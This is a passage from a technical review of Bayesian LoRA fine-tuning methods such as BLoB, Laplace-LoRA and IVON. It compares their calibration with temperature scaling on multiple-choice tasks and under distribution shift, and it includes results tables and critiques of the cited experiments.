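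The sampler needs many steps because the step size must be small enough for the direction that the data constrain most sharply, which makes loosely constrained directions move slowly. In the two-weight example, the loose direction takes 19 times as long as the tight one to lose the influence of its starting point. Suppose an adapter has one direction with a precision of 10,000 and another with only the prior's precision of 1. With a stable step size of about 0.0002, the second direction loses 0.01% of its distance from the mean per step, so about 60% of that distance remains after 5,000 steps. Rescaling each direction by its curvature reduces the problem but requires estimating the curvature. Accurate sampling does not guarantee good predictions either, since Wenzel and colleagues needed a cold posterior for their sampled networks to beat a single one.

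### Has richer covariance beaten mean-field?

On the six multiple-choice tasks, it has not done so by a convincing margin. The table gives each paper's averages over the tasks, alongside BLoB's on the same model. BLoB's ECE on Llama-3.1-8B is the average that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Alternative | Correlations between weights | Model | NLL | BLoB's NLL | ECE (%) | BLoB's ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
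| ScalaBL | Within each row of A | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| TFB on BLoB's means | Almost none | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| C-LoRA | Through a small random matrix | Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | Through inducing variables | Llama-2-7B | 0.56 | 0.53 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Laplace-LoRA | Kronecker-factored | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.29 | 15.5 | 3.7 |

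Apart from Laplace-LoRA, the alternatives differ from BLoB by at most 0.05 in NLL and 0.3 points in ECE. Tuning changes results by more than that. When *Bayesian-LoRA* searched over learning rate and weight decay, its method's ECE fell from 4.9% to 2.7% on Winogrande-small but rose from 3.0% to 7.9% on Winogrande-medium, where the search improved accuracy and NLL at the expense of calibration. Researchers tune the method they propose and usually run rival methods with published settings or copy their published results. A small win for the new method is therefore roughly what we would expect if the two methods were equally good.

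This also applies to BLoB, which became the reference method because of comparisons in its own paper. Laplace-LoRA's poor results in the table come from a paper that proposed a competing method, and they are poor mostly because of two tasks where the noise was probably too large. Tests by groups that proposed neither method are stronger evidence.

Two of the experiments, which compare the diagonal and Kronecker versions of Laplace-LoRA and the three noise shapes of TFB, avoid most of these problems because they hold the trained weights fixed and change only the noise. In both, once the overall amount of noise was tuned, its structure changed NLL by about 0.01. These results are averages over familiar questions, where the effect of noise on NLL depends mostly on its amount. Such averages can easily miss the errors of a factorised posterior, which occur in particular directions in weight space.

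## Calibration on data like the training data

Wang and colleagues provided the first evidence that a mean-field adapter improves calibration. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the six tasks for 5,000 steps, with one set of hyperparameters and three random seeds per method, and held out no data for tuning. The test questions come from the same datasets as the training questions, so the results measure calibration only on data like the training data.

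### BLoB on Llama-2-7B

The table compares predictions from plain LoRA fine-tuning, BLoB with its posterior means, BLoB averaged over ten weight samples, and Laplace-LoRA as Wang and colleagues reimplemented it.

| Task | ECE (%): plain | BLoB, means | BLoB, sampled | Laplace | NLL: plain | BLoB, means | BLoB, sampled | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 29.8 | 20.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 3.17 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
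| ARC-Challenge | 29.0 | 20.6 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 2.85 | 1.19 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.1 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 33.3 | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Winogrande-medium | 20.6 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| OpenBookQA | 12.6 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| BoolQ | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

On Winogrande-small, accuracy was 69.0% for plain fine-tuning, 70.9% for BLoB using only its posterior means, and 69.1% for BLoB with sampling. If all the calibration error is overconfidence, average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which would be about 99%, 92% and 78%. By this estimate, BLoB with sampling was about as accurate as plain fine-tuning but much less confident.

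BLoB's confidence on these two-option questions does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 69% of them right and states 69% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero and an NLL of 0.62, slightly better than BLoB's 0.63. BLoB's confidence is more useful on the larger two-option datasets. It reached an NLL of 0.54 on Winogrande-medium and 0.31 on BoolQ, while a model with constant confidence equal to its accuracy on each dataset would have 0.58 and 0.39.

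Laplace-LoRA beat BLoB on Winogrande-small and matched it on BoolQ, but did badly on the two ARC tasks. Its training failed on ARC-Challenge under the shared settings, so Wang and colleagues used different settings there. On ARC-Easy its accuracy was 80.1%, against 85.7% for plain fine-tuning. In the original Laplace-LoRA experiments, Yang and colleagues reported an NLL of 0.49 on ARC-Easy, compared with 0.88 in Wang and colleagues' runs, and an average ECE over the six tasks of 5.1%, the same as BLoB's. The training settings differed, so this doesn't establish a tie, but BLoB's lead over Laplace-LoRA depends a good deal on which group's Laplace-LoRA results are used.

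The ensemble baseline also looks unsound. Wang and colleagues averaged the logits of three plain adapters, and on BoolQ the ensemble had an NLL of 0.57, against 0.32 for a single adapter. Because the loss is convex in the logits, the ensemble's NLL cannot exceed the average NLL of its members. The members must therefore have been much worse than the single adapters in the same table, perhaps because they trained for longer.

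Almost nothing changed on BoolQ, because two passes over its data had not yet made the plain adapter overconfident.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on RoBERTa-base with five text-classification tasks. BLoB lowered NLL relative to plain fine-tuning on all five, but Laplace-LoRA had lower ECE than BLoB on three. BLoB also lost about two points of accuracy on the two largest datasets, which they attribute to the small model underfitting.

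### Training under noise or sampling?

Unlike plain fine-tuning, BLoB trains with noise in the weights, which changes the learned means, and averages predictions over noisy weights at test time, which makes each prediction take ten times as much compute. Comparing predictions from the posterior means with those from the plain adapter isolates the effect of training with noise. Comparing the sampled predictions with those from the means isolates the effect of averaging.

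In a second test, Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same six tasks, with five runs per method, and reported both kinds of prediction for BLoB and IVON. The table gives averages over the tasks. The last column in each half is the share of the total improvement that the means alone achieve.

| Experiment | ECE (%): plain | Means | Sampled | Share at the means | NLL: plain | Means | Sampled | Share at the means |
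|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB, Llama-2-7B, 5,000 steps | 18.1 | 12.1 | 5.1 | 46% | 1.53 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 84% |
| BLoB, Llama-2-7B, five passes | 16.2 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 39% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 74% |
| BLoB, Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 59% | 1.74 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 89% |
| IVON, Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 63% | 1.74 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 86% |

Most of the improvement in NLL, and roughly half of the improvement in ECE, does not require sampling. The two shares differ because a few extreme mistakes dominate NLL. A wrong answer adds 8.1 nats to the total at 99.97% confidence but only 3.0 at 95%, so reducing extreme confidence lowers NLL a lot while changing ECE by only a few points. Sampling then removes much of the remaining, less extreme overconfidence.

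The split depends somewhat on the order of the two steps. In the Llama-3.1-8B results in the previous section, BLoB's means alone achieved 71% of the total NLL improvement, but adding noise to a plain adapter trained without noise achieved 53%. The two shares sum to more than 100% because both steps correct the same overconfidence. The shares in the table apply when the step that takes less compute comes first, which is the order that matters in practice.

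#### Why noise in training helps the means

Plain fine-tuning keeps raising confidence because a larger logit lead for the right answer always lowers the training loss. Noise in A changes this because the adapter's output is then B times a random vector, so enlarging B enlarges the lead and the noise together. For example, if the right answer's average lead is twice its standard deviation, that ratio stays the same as B grows.

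| Scale of B | Average lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 0.0000001 | 0.08 |

Without noise, the loss falls at every step down the table. With noise, it reaches a minimum and then rises, because the occasional draw that favours the wrong answer gives it more and more probability. Training therefore no longer favours enlarging B past that minimum.

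The same example shows why predictions from the means remain overconfident. In the third row, the means give a lead of 8 and a probability of 99.97%, while averaging predictions over sampled weights gives about 97%. The example is simplified, since the pretrained model contributes part of the lead without noise, and training can also improve the ratio by enlarging the means of A.

#### Accuracy, and IVON's different balance

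Sampling from BLoB usually lowers accuracy somewhat. On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy was 77.7% with the plain adapter, 78.7% with BLoB's means, and 77.6% with sampling. On Llama-3.2-3B, the corresponding averages were 79.5%, 80.1%, and 78.4%, and the largest drop from sampling was on Winogrande-small, from 72.2% to 68.4%.

IVON's accuracy was 80.8% using its means and 80.7% using sampled predictions. Both are well above AdamW's 79.5%, given the variation between the five runs. On Winogrande-small it reached 72.5%, against 70.3% for AdamW and 68.4% for sampled BLoB. But it corrected much less of the overconfidence. Its NLL on Winogrande-small was 1.04, worse than assigning 50% to each answer, and its ECE was 19.1%. On BoolQ, however, its ECE of 1.2% was the lowest of any method.

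In Cong and colleagues' averages, sampled IVON had an ECE of 10.1% and an NLL of 0.65, against 5.4% and 0.52 for BLoB and 8.2% and 0.55 for Laplace-LoRA with correlated weights. These figures don't support their description of IVON's calibration as comparable to that of the other Bayesian methods. I would expect this gap from a posterior as cold as IVON's, since small noise leaves both the accuracy and the overconfidence mostly intact. Cong and colleagues also note that widening the posterior at test time improves calibration but lowers accuracy, so IVON's results depend partly on that setting. Their figures include the 10% pruning from section 4, so they don't show the effect of variational training alone.

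These are still the most useful numbers on BLoB, because a group promoting a rival method reproduced BLoB's calibration gains on a different model.

### How much depends on an overtrained baseline

Few practitioners would train for 31 passes over 640 questions without checking. On Winogrande-small, training the plain adapter for five passes, as in section 1, cut its ECE to 19.6% and its NLL to 0.82. Both are slightly better than the results for BLoB's means after 5,000 steps (20.6% and 0.91), though the five-pass run's accuracy was about two points lower.

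BLoB trained for five passes still had a lower ECE (10.4%) and NLL (0.65) than the plain adapter. However, its NLL advantage on this task shrank from 2.54 to 0.17, and its accuracy was 66.7% against 68.6%. The table shows this advantage, the plain adapter's NLL minus that of sampled BLoB, for every task.

| Task | Training examples | Passes in 5,000 steps | Advantage after 5,000 steps | Advantage after five passes |
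|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 640 | 31 | 2.54 | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,120 | 18 | 2.07 | 0.64 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,250 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Winogrande-medium | 2,560 | 8 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,960 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| BoolQ | 9,430 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

When every dataset is trained for the same number of steps, BLoB's advantage over the plain adapter shrinks consistently as dataset size grows, but this pattern disappears when every dataset gets the same number of passes. On BoolQ, where BLoB seemed to offer no gain under fixed steps, five passes raised the plain adapter's ECE to 9.7% and its NLL to 0.67, while BLoB stayed at 3.7% and 0.31. The large gains on the smallest datasets therefore mostly reflect how many times the plain adapter was trained on the same questions.

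BLoB's own results hardly depend on the schedule. Its average NLL was 0.53 in the first run and 0.54 in the second, while the plain adapter's was 1.53 and 0.98. Someone who can't tell when to stop training therefore benefits from a method that tolerates the wrong choice. The ensemble is also more believable in the second run, where it averaged an NLL of 0.73 and an ECE of 12.5%. BLoB's means matched that ECE and had a lower NLL (0.65), with one adapter and one forward pass.

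### Temperature scaling as the rival

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Cong and colleagues compared their methods with temperature scaling. Yang and colleagues compared Laplace-LoRA with it. They trained Llama-2-7B on 80% of each training set and used the other 20% first to choose the checkpoint with the best accuracy, then to fit either the temperature or Laplace-LoRA's prior.

| Method | Share of data used for training | Average ECE (%) | Average NLL |
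|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 80% | 18.0 | 1.42 |
| Plain adapter + temperature | 80% | 6.4 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA, prior tuned on held-out data | 80% | 4.8 | 0.57 |
| Laplace-LoRA, no held-out data | 100% | 5.1 | 0.60 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, recovered nearly all of the calibration gain. Yang and colleagues fairly call it "very competitive" and claim only a slight advantage for their method.

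#### The Qwen3 results

Samplawski and colleagues made the same comparison for BLoB in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference, August 2026), using newer models and four seeds. They had proposed a variational method of their own, ScalaBL, so they had no obvious interest in showing that a simple baseline is good enough. The table gives their OpenBookQA results for Qwen3 at five sizes.

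| Model size (billions of weights) | ECE (%): plain | Plain + temperature | BLoB, sampled | NLL: plain | Plain + temperature | BLoB, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20.9 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 1.21 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 1.7 | 10.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 14 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

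At 1.7 billion weights and above, the two methods are indistinguishable, and BLoB needs ten passes per question to achieve this. The plain adapter also improves steadily with model size, so there is less to correct.

OpenBookQA is the text task most favorable to temperature scaling, though. On the two ARC tasks, BLoB had lower NLL than temperature scaling at every model size except 14 billion parameters. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.090 against 0.105 on ARC-Easy and 0.258 against 0.277 on ARC-Challenge. Part of this difference comes from BLoB's slightly higher accuracy, which temperature scaling can't provide because it doesn't change the model's top answer.

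Samplawski and colleagues also tested tasks with images, where the order reverses. The results below are NLL and ECE for Qwen3-VL-8B, the version of the model that also takes images.

| Task | NLL: plain | Plain + temperature | BLoB, sampled | ECE (%): plain + temperature | BLoB, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (yes-or-no questions on radiology images) | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
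| MMStar (visual perception and reasoning) | 4.29 | 0.96 | 1.25 | 8.5 | 17.5 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 4.76 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 9.7 | 17.1 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA (match a plot to its formula) | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Samplawski and colleagues tested three model sizes with images, and temperature scaling had a lower NLL than BLoB in ten of twelve comparisons. The gap is widest on MMStar, where the model is often wrong. A plausible reason is that the temperature is fitted to the model's errors on held-out data, while the amount of noise in BLoB comes mainly from settings copied from the original Llama-2 experiments. Those settings don't adjust to the difficulty of the task.

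The comparison is also somewhat unequal because temperature scaling is tuned on several hundred extra labels that BLoB doesn't use. Choosing BLoB's prior scale on the same held-out questions might close much of the gap.

#### Two oddities in the Winogrande results

Samplawski and colleagues also trained on Winogrande at several dataset sizes, with 30,164 held-out questions for fitting the temperature. On the largest training set, fitting a temperature worsened the test NLL at all five model sizes, for example from 0.362 to 0.369 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.700 to 0.750 with the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

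That should not happen, because T = 1 leaves the model unchanged and was available to the fit, and 30,164 questions are more than enough to fit one number. Either the optimiser stopped too early or the held-out questions differ from the test questions. The second is possible because the held-out questions come from a part of the training data that the smaller sets leave out. In either case, the Winogrande comparisons probably make temperature scaling look worse than it is.

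BLoB also behaved oddly on small models. With Qwen3-0.6B on Winogrande-small, it had the lowest ECE of the nine methods, 1.6%, but only because it had learned nothing and was guessing with close to 50% confidence. Its accuracy was 50.1%, against 57.4% for plain fine-tuning. On the 1.7-billion-weight model it scored 53.4% against 59.7%. The noise settings were chosen for a seven-billion-weight model and are probably too strong for these two. From 4 billion weights upwards, sampled BLoB was between one and two points more accurate than the plain adapter on this task, so BLoB does not always lose accuracy as it did on the Llama models.

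### What the six tasks can measure

A single temperature does so well on several of the six tasks partly because those tasks mostly test how well a method corrects a model's confidence (see section 1).

Samplawski and colleagues therefore looked for tasks with more to learn. On one of these, SymbolicRegressionQA, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.3% to 96.6%. But with 10,000 training examples and about two passes over them, the plain adapter was already well calibrated, and BLoB made its NLL slightly worse. On MathVerse, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.3% and raised NLL from 1.75 to 4.76, so the model became overconfident while learning almost nothing else. A good test for a Bayesian adapter needs a task that the model can learn from the training data, but too little of that data to learn it fully.

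Winogrande comes closest among the text tasks, because its training sets are nested and share one test set. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training examples | Passes in 5,000 steps | Accuracy (%): plain | BLoB | ECE (%): plain | BLoB | NLL: plain | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 71.7 | 73.9 | 26.4 | 12.6 | 3.03 | 0.72 |
| 640 | 31 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 22.7 | 10.8 | 2.61 | 0.61 |
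| 2,558 | 8 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 17.0 | 6.6 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 85.9 | 85.0 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that all methods converge as the training set grows, and that Bayesian adapters are most useful when data are scarce. The methods clearly converge in this experiment, but the cause is less clear because the number of passes falls from 125 to two as the training set grows. Wang and colleagues found no such convergence when they used five passes throughout, although they compared different tasks rather than different amounts of data from one task. A cleaner experiment would vary the size of one dataset at a fixed number of passes.

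Even on 160 examples, BLoB did not do well in absolute terms. Its accuracy was 73.9%, but its NLL of 0.72 is worse than random guessing would give. A larger dataset helped far more than a better posterior. Going from 640 to 2,558 examples raised the plain adapter's accuracy by five points.

### The case for the Bayesian adapter

The main objection to temperature scaling is that it needs labelled data that the adapter has not trained on, which Yang and colleagues stress is a real drawback when data are scarce. In the Winogrande experiments, the held-out set was 47 times the size of the 640-example training set, and anyone who had those labels would train on them. In the table above, plain fine-tuning on 10,234 examples had a lower NLL (0.36) than a temperature-scaled adapter trained on 640 (0.58).

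A fairer test takes the held-out data from the training set, as Yang and colleagues did. This lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points on average, although the different stopping points make that figure uncertain. On Winogrande-small, an adapter with its temperature fitted on 128 held-out questions had an ECE of 12.8%, while Laplace-LoRA reached 2.1% with no held-out data. In the RoBERTa-large experiments from section 3, fitting a temperature on 13 held-out examples did more harm than good. The argument from scarce data is therefore sound for a few hundred examples or fewer, but weakens at a few thousand.

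These comparisons leave out a way to fit a temperature without giving up training data for the final adapter. One could train on four-fifths of the data, predict the remaining fifth, and rotate until every example has a held-out prediction, then fit one temperature to all the predictions and train the final adapter on everything. This takes five extra training runs. Samplawski and colleagues put a typical run at 5 to 20 minutes, so for a model that will answer many questions, the extra runs will probably take less compute than ten forward passes per question. The temperature would be fitted to predictions from adapters trained on slightly less data than the final one, which might bias it a little.

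Yang and colleagues also answer the early-stopping objection. They measured calibration every 1,000 steps and found that Laplace-LoRA still helped a great deal at the checkpoint with the best test accuracy. But overconfidence grows while accuracy is still improving, so the most accurate checkpoint usually doesn't have the best NLL. Stopping on NLL would be a stronger baseline, but it would again require held-out data.

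*Bayesian-LoRA* objects on more principled grounds that rescaling the outputs afterwards leaves the overfitted weights unchanged. That is true, and it matters if better weights give better answers or confidence that ranks answers better. BLoB's posterior means do tend to be slightly more accurate than a plain adapter, by perhaps one percentage point on familiar questions. *Bayesian-LoRA* also objects that a temperature fitted on familiar data fails on unfamiliar data, but that claim needs tests under distribution shift.

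Temperature scaling and variational training can also be combined, though the published comparisons treat them as alternatives. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* applies its temperature baseline to the plain adapter. A temperature could instead be fitted to BLoB's posterior means, which would keep the gain from training under noise and need only one pass per question. If this matched ten sampled passes on questions like the training data, as the near-ties on OpenBookQA suggest it might, the extra computation for sampling would be worthwhile only if it helped elsewhere.

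## Behaviour under distribution shift and in choosing what to label

If one fitted temperature does nearly as well as ten sampled passes on familiar questions, the main reason to sample is to do better on unfamiliar ones. In principle, sampled adapters can disagree more on those questions, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence only where it should be lower.

Suppose a model has two input features, and the second is zero in every training example. The data might put the first weight at 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. They carry no information about the second weight, which keeps its prior, say a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The familiar input (1, 0) has a logit gap of 3 and a confidence of 95%. The unfamiliar input (1, 1) has the same average gap, but uncertainty in the second weight gives the gap a standard deviation of about 4, and averaging the predictions over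 that uncertainty lowers the confidence to 75%. An ordinary model with the second weight at zero would be 95% confident in both cases.

Papers on Bayesian adapters tend to run together three claims about unfamiliar inputs, which need different tests:

- Calibration under shift: the model's confidence still matches its accuracy on questions unlike the training data. ECE and NLL on shifted test sets measure this.
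- Higher uncertainty on errors: wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Testing this requires a comparison between the two groups.
- Detection of unfamiliar inputs: the uncertainty score reveals whether a question resembles the training data, whether or not the answer is right.

A model that gets 30% of physics questions right and assigns 30% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

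### Two theoretical doubts

#### Uncertainty between clusters of data

When the training data form two separate clusters, a good uncertainty estimate should widen in the gap between them. Andrew Foong and colleagues proved in 2020 that a mean-field Gaussian often cannot represent this widening in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs). Along a line through the origin, the variance of the prediction at a point between two inputs is at most the sum of the variances at those inputs. If the variance is low at both clusters, it must also be fairly low between them. Deeper networks can represent higher uncertainty in the gap, but in their experiments variational training usually did not produce it.

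The proof does not cover adapters, which sit inside dozens of nonlinear layers and have random weights only in A. A weaker limit holds for each adapted layer. The variance of the noise the layer adds along one rank direction, Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ² hⱼ², is a convex function of the input h, so the variance halfway between two inputs is at most the average of the variances at those inputs. With every standard deviation at 0.2, the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) each give a variance of 0.16, and the input (1, 1) gives 0.08. Any Gaussian over A has this property, even with correlated weights. An adapter can therefore be more uncertain between clusters only if the pretrained layers map the intermediate questions to hidden states that do not lie between those of the clusters, or if the answers there are more sensitive to noise.

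Odgers and colleagues' result from section 4 is a more direct reason for concern. A mean-field posterior gives too little variance to inputs that combine familiar features in a new way, and an exam question from a new subject may well be such an input.

#### Averaging that adds noise

Pavel Izmailov and colleagues raised the opposite concern in a 2021 paper on corrupted images. They sampled network weights from a close approximation to the exact posterior. The averaged predictions were better than those of an ordinarily trained network on clean images but worse on many corrupted ones.

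Their explanation relies on the same effect as the two-feature example. In pictures of handwritten digits, some pixels near the edge are always black, so the weights attached to them keep their whole prior spread. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks those weights to zero. When image noise brightens these pixels at test time, they have no effect on the ordinary network, but they add a different random signal to each sampled network. This only lowers confidence in the linear example, but in a deep network the random signal passes through later layers and can corrupt the answer.

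Most of this mechanism carries over to an adapter. If the fine-tuning questions never activate an input feature, only the KL term acts on the corresponding standard deviations in A, so they grow towards the prior's 0.2. A new question that activates the feature then adds random output along the columns of B. This does limited damage because the frozen weights still process the feature as they did before fine-tuning, and the noise can affect each layer's output in only eight directions. The comparison with ordinary training also differs, because plain LoRA uses little or no weight decay. Its unused entries of A stay near their random starting values, which are about 0.02 in size, so they are nonzero but much smaller than BLoB's noise.

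If the effect were strong in BLoB, sampling would reduce accuracy more on shifted questions than on familiar ones. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy averaged over four shifted test sets was 55.1% both with the posterior means and with ten samples.

Adding noise to a finished adapter, as Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) does, looks riskier. Samplawski and colleagues trained Qwen3 models at four sizes to evaluate logic circuits, then tested them on the same kind of problem written as formulas. TFB was 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points less accurate than the plain adapter on circuits and 3.4 to 11.3 points less accurate on formulas. The loss in accuracy was larger on the unfamiliar format, as Izmailov and colleagues' account predicts.

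### BLoB on harder science questions

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, and tested it on other subjects without further training. The two ARC tasks represent a small shift, and the college chemistry and physics questions from the MMLU exam collection represent a larger one.

| Method | ECE (%): ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Chemistry | Physics | NLL: ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Chemistry | Physics |
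|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 22.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 29.6 | 1.16 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 1.66 |
| BLoB, means | 14.0 | 10.7 | 15.1 | 22.9 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| BLoB, sampled | 9.6 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 18.3 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 5.8 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Ensemble of three | 7.6 | 6.4 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.28 | 1.39 |

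BLoB cut the plain adapter's ECE by more than half on three of the four test sets, and from 29.6% to 18.3% on the fourth, physics. It has no clear advantage over Laplace-LoRA or the ensemble, which both average an NLL of 1.06 over the four sets, compared with 1.07 for BLoB. As on familiar questions, most of BLoB's improvement in NLL over the plain adapter comes from the posterior means.

The two college subjects are weak evidence because their test sets are tiny. The reported accuracies are consistent with 96 questions per subject, so an accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about five points. Small test sets also inflate ECE, and by a rough calculation even a perfectly calibrated model would score around 10% here. BLoB's 9.8% on chemistry is therefore about as low as can be expected, and the differences between 9.8%, 10.8% and 12.0% are not meaningful.

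The model also performs poorly on these subjects. Assigning 25% to each of four options gives an NLL of 1.39. BLoB merely matches that on chemistry and is worse on physics, where no method exceeded 33% accuracy. If the calibration error on physics is all overconfidence, average confidence is about 50% for BLoB and 58% for the plain adapter, on questions where accuracy is close to chance. Averaging lowered confidence, but by only a small part of the amount needed.

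Wang and colleagues report results on OpenBookQA itself in two tables, but the figures for the ensemble and for the adapter trained with weight decay are swapped between the two. At least one table is mislabelled, so the ensemble's good results under shift are hard to interpret.

Wang and colleagues did not test temperature scaling here either, so their experiment does not show whether BLoB's extra uncertainty on unfamiliar questions goes beyond what a global correction would produce.

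### Does a fitted temperature go stale?

*Bayesian-LoRA* argues that a temperature fitted on familiar questions fails on unfamiliar ones. It tests this claim, also with Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. The larger shifts are four groups of MMLU subjects (computer science, engineering, law and health), and the table gives the average over the four.

| Method | Average ECE (%) | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|
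| Plain adapter | 35.5 | 2.08 |
| Plain adapter + temperature | 18.2 | 1.41 |
| BLoB | 19.2 | 1.79 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 17.2 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 15.2 | 1.28 |

A temperature fitted on elementary science halved the calibration error on the four college-level and professional subjects and gave a lower NLL than BLoB on all of them. Bayesian-LoRA, which uses a more elaborate posterior with inducing variables, did best overall, though Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE on engineering, at 12.8% against Bayesian-LoRA's 20.4%. On the two ARC tasks, where the shift was smaller, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE, and BLoB had a lower NLL than the temperature-scaled adapter.

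These comparisons are rough. Temperature scaling cannot change a model's top answer, yet the table lists 44.4% accuracy on engineering with it and 41.2% without it, so the two rows must come from different training runs. The computer science NLLs for BLoB (1.38) and Bayes by Backprop both match the figures Wang and colleagues published for chemistry, which suggests that someone copied the wrong column. Bayesian-LoRA's label smoothing could also explain part of its lead.

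Samplawski and colleagues ran the better-controlled test. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on OpenBookQA with one code base and four seeds, and fitted the temperature on 500 held-out OpenBookQA questions. They then tested the models on five subjects in a corrected version of MMLU (biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics), because the original contains faulty questions. The table shows averages over the five subjects.

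| Model size (billions of weights) | ECE (%): plain | Plain + temperature | BLoB, sampled | NLL: plain | Plain + temperature | BLoB, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30.6 | 14.2 | 13.7 | 1.72 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 1.7 | 23.7 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 25.7 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 1.60 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 21.8 | 12.6 | 14.9 | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 14 | 20.8 | 10.9 | 17.1 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

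The temperature-scaled adapter had a lower NLL than BLoB in 14 of 15 comparisons on models with at least 4 billion weights. The exception was biology at 8 billion weights, where BLoB was also five points more accurate. The NLL gap was widest in the largest model, although the two methods had tied at that size on familiar OpenBookQA questions.

This result counts against the central argument. If BLoB's samples disagreed more on unfamiliar questions, BLoB should do better there than a fixed temperature that matches it on familiar ones. It did worse, so the spread of its samples cannot have grown enough to offset the model's misplaced confidence. That fits the earlier estimate that BLoB's noise is nearly the same size for every input and depends on settings chosen for a different model. These test sets are also small, with about 75 to 100 questions each, but all the methods answered the same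 questions, so differences between methods are more reliable than the individual scores.

Other Bayesian methods did better than BLoB at 14 billion weights, but none beat temperature scaling. The ensemble of ten averaged an NLL of 0.68, and ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA each averaged 0.70.

Samplawski and colleagues include this test only for comparison with earlier work, because fine-tuning on OpenBookQA gives the model little new information. They propose two distribution shifts of their own.

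### A change of notation

Their Circuit Logic task gives the model a Boolean circuit drawn in text characters, with a true or false value for each input, and asks for the output. The same problem can also be written as a logical formula. They trained on 10,000 problems in one notation and tested on 1,000 in the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model size (billions of weights) | Accuracy (%): plain | BLoB | NLL: plain | Plain + temperature | BLoB |
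|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Formulas | 0.6 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Circuits | Formulas | 1.7 | 78.4 | 66.4 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Circuits | Formulas | 4 | 66.0 | 80.3 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Circuits | Formulas | 8 | 82.3 | 83.0 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Formulas | Circuits | 0.6 | 62.5 | 63.2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Formulas | Circuits | 1.7 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
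| Formulas | Circuits | 4 | 61.3 | 62.5 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Formulas | Circuits | 8 | 64.5 | 74.0 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

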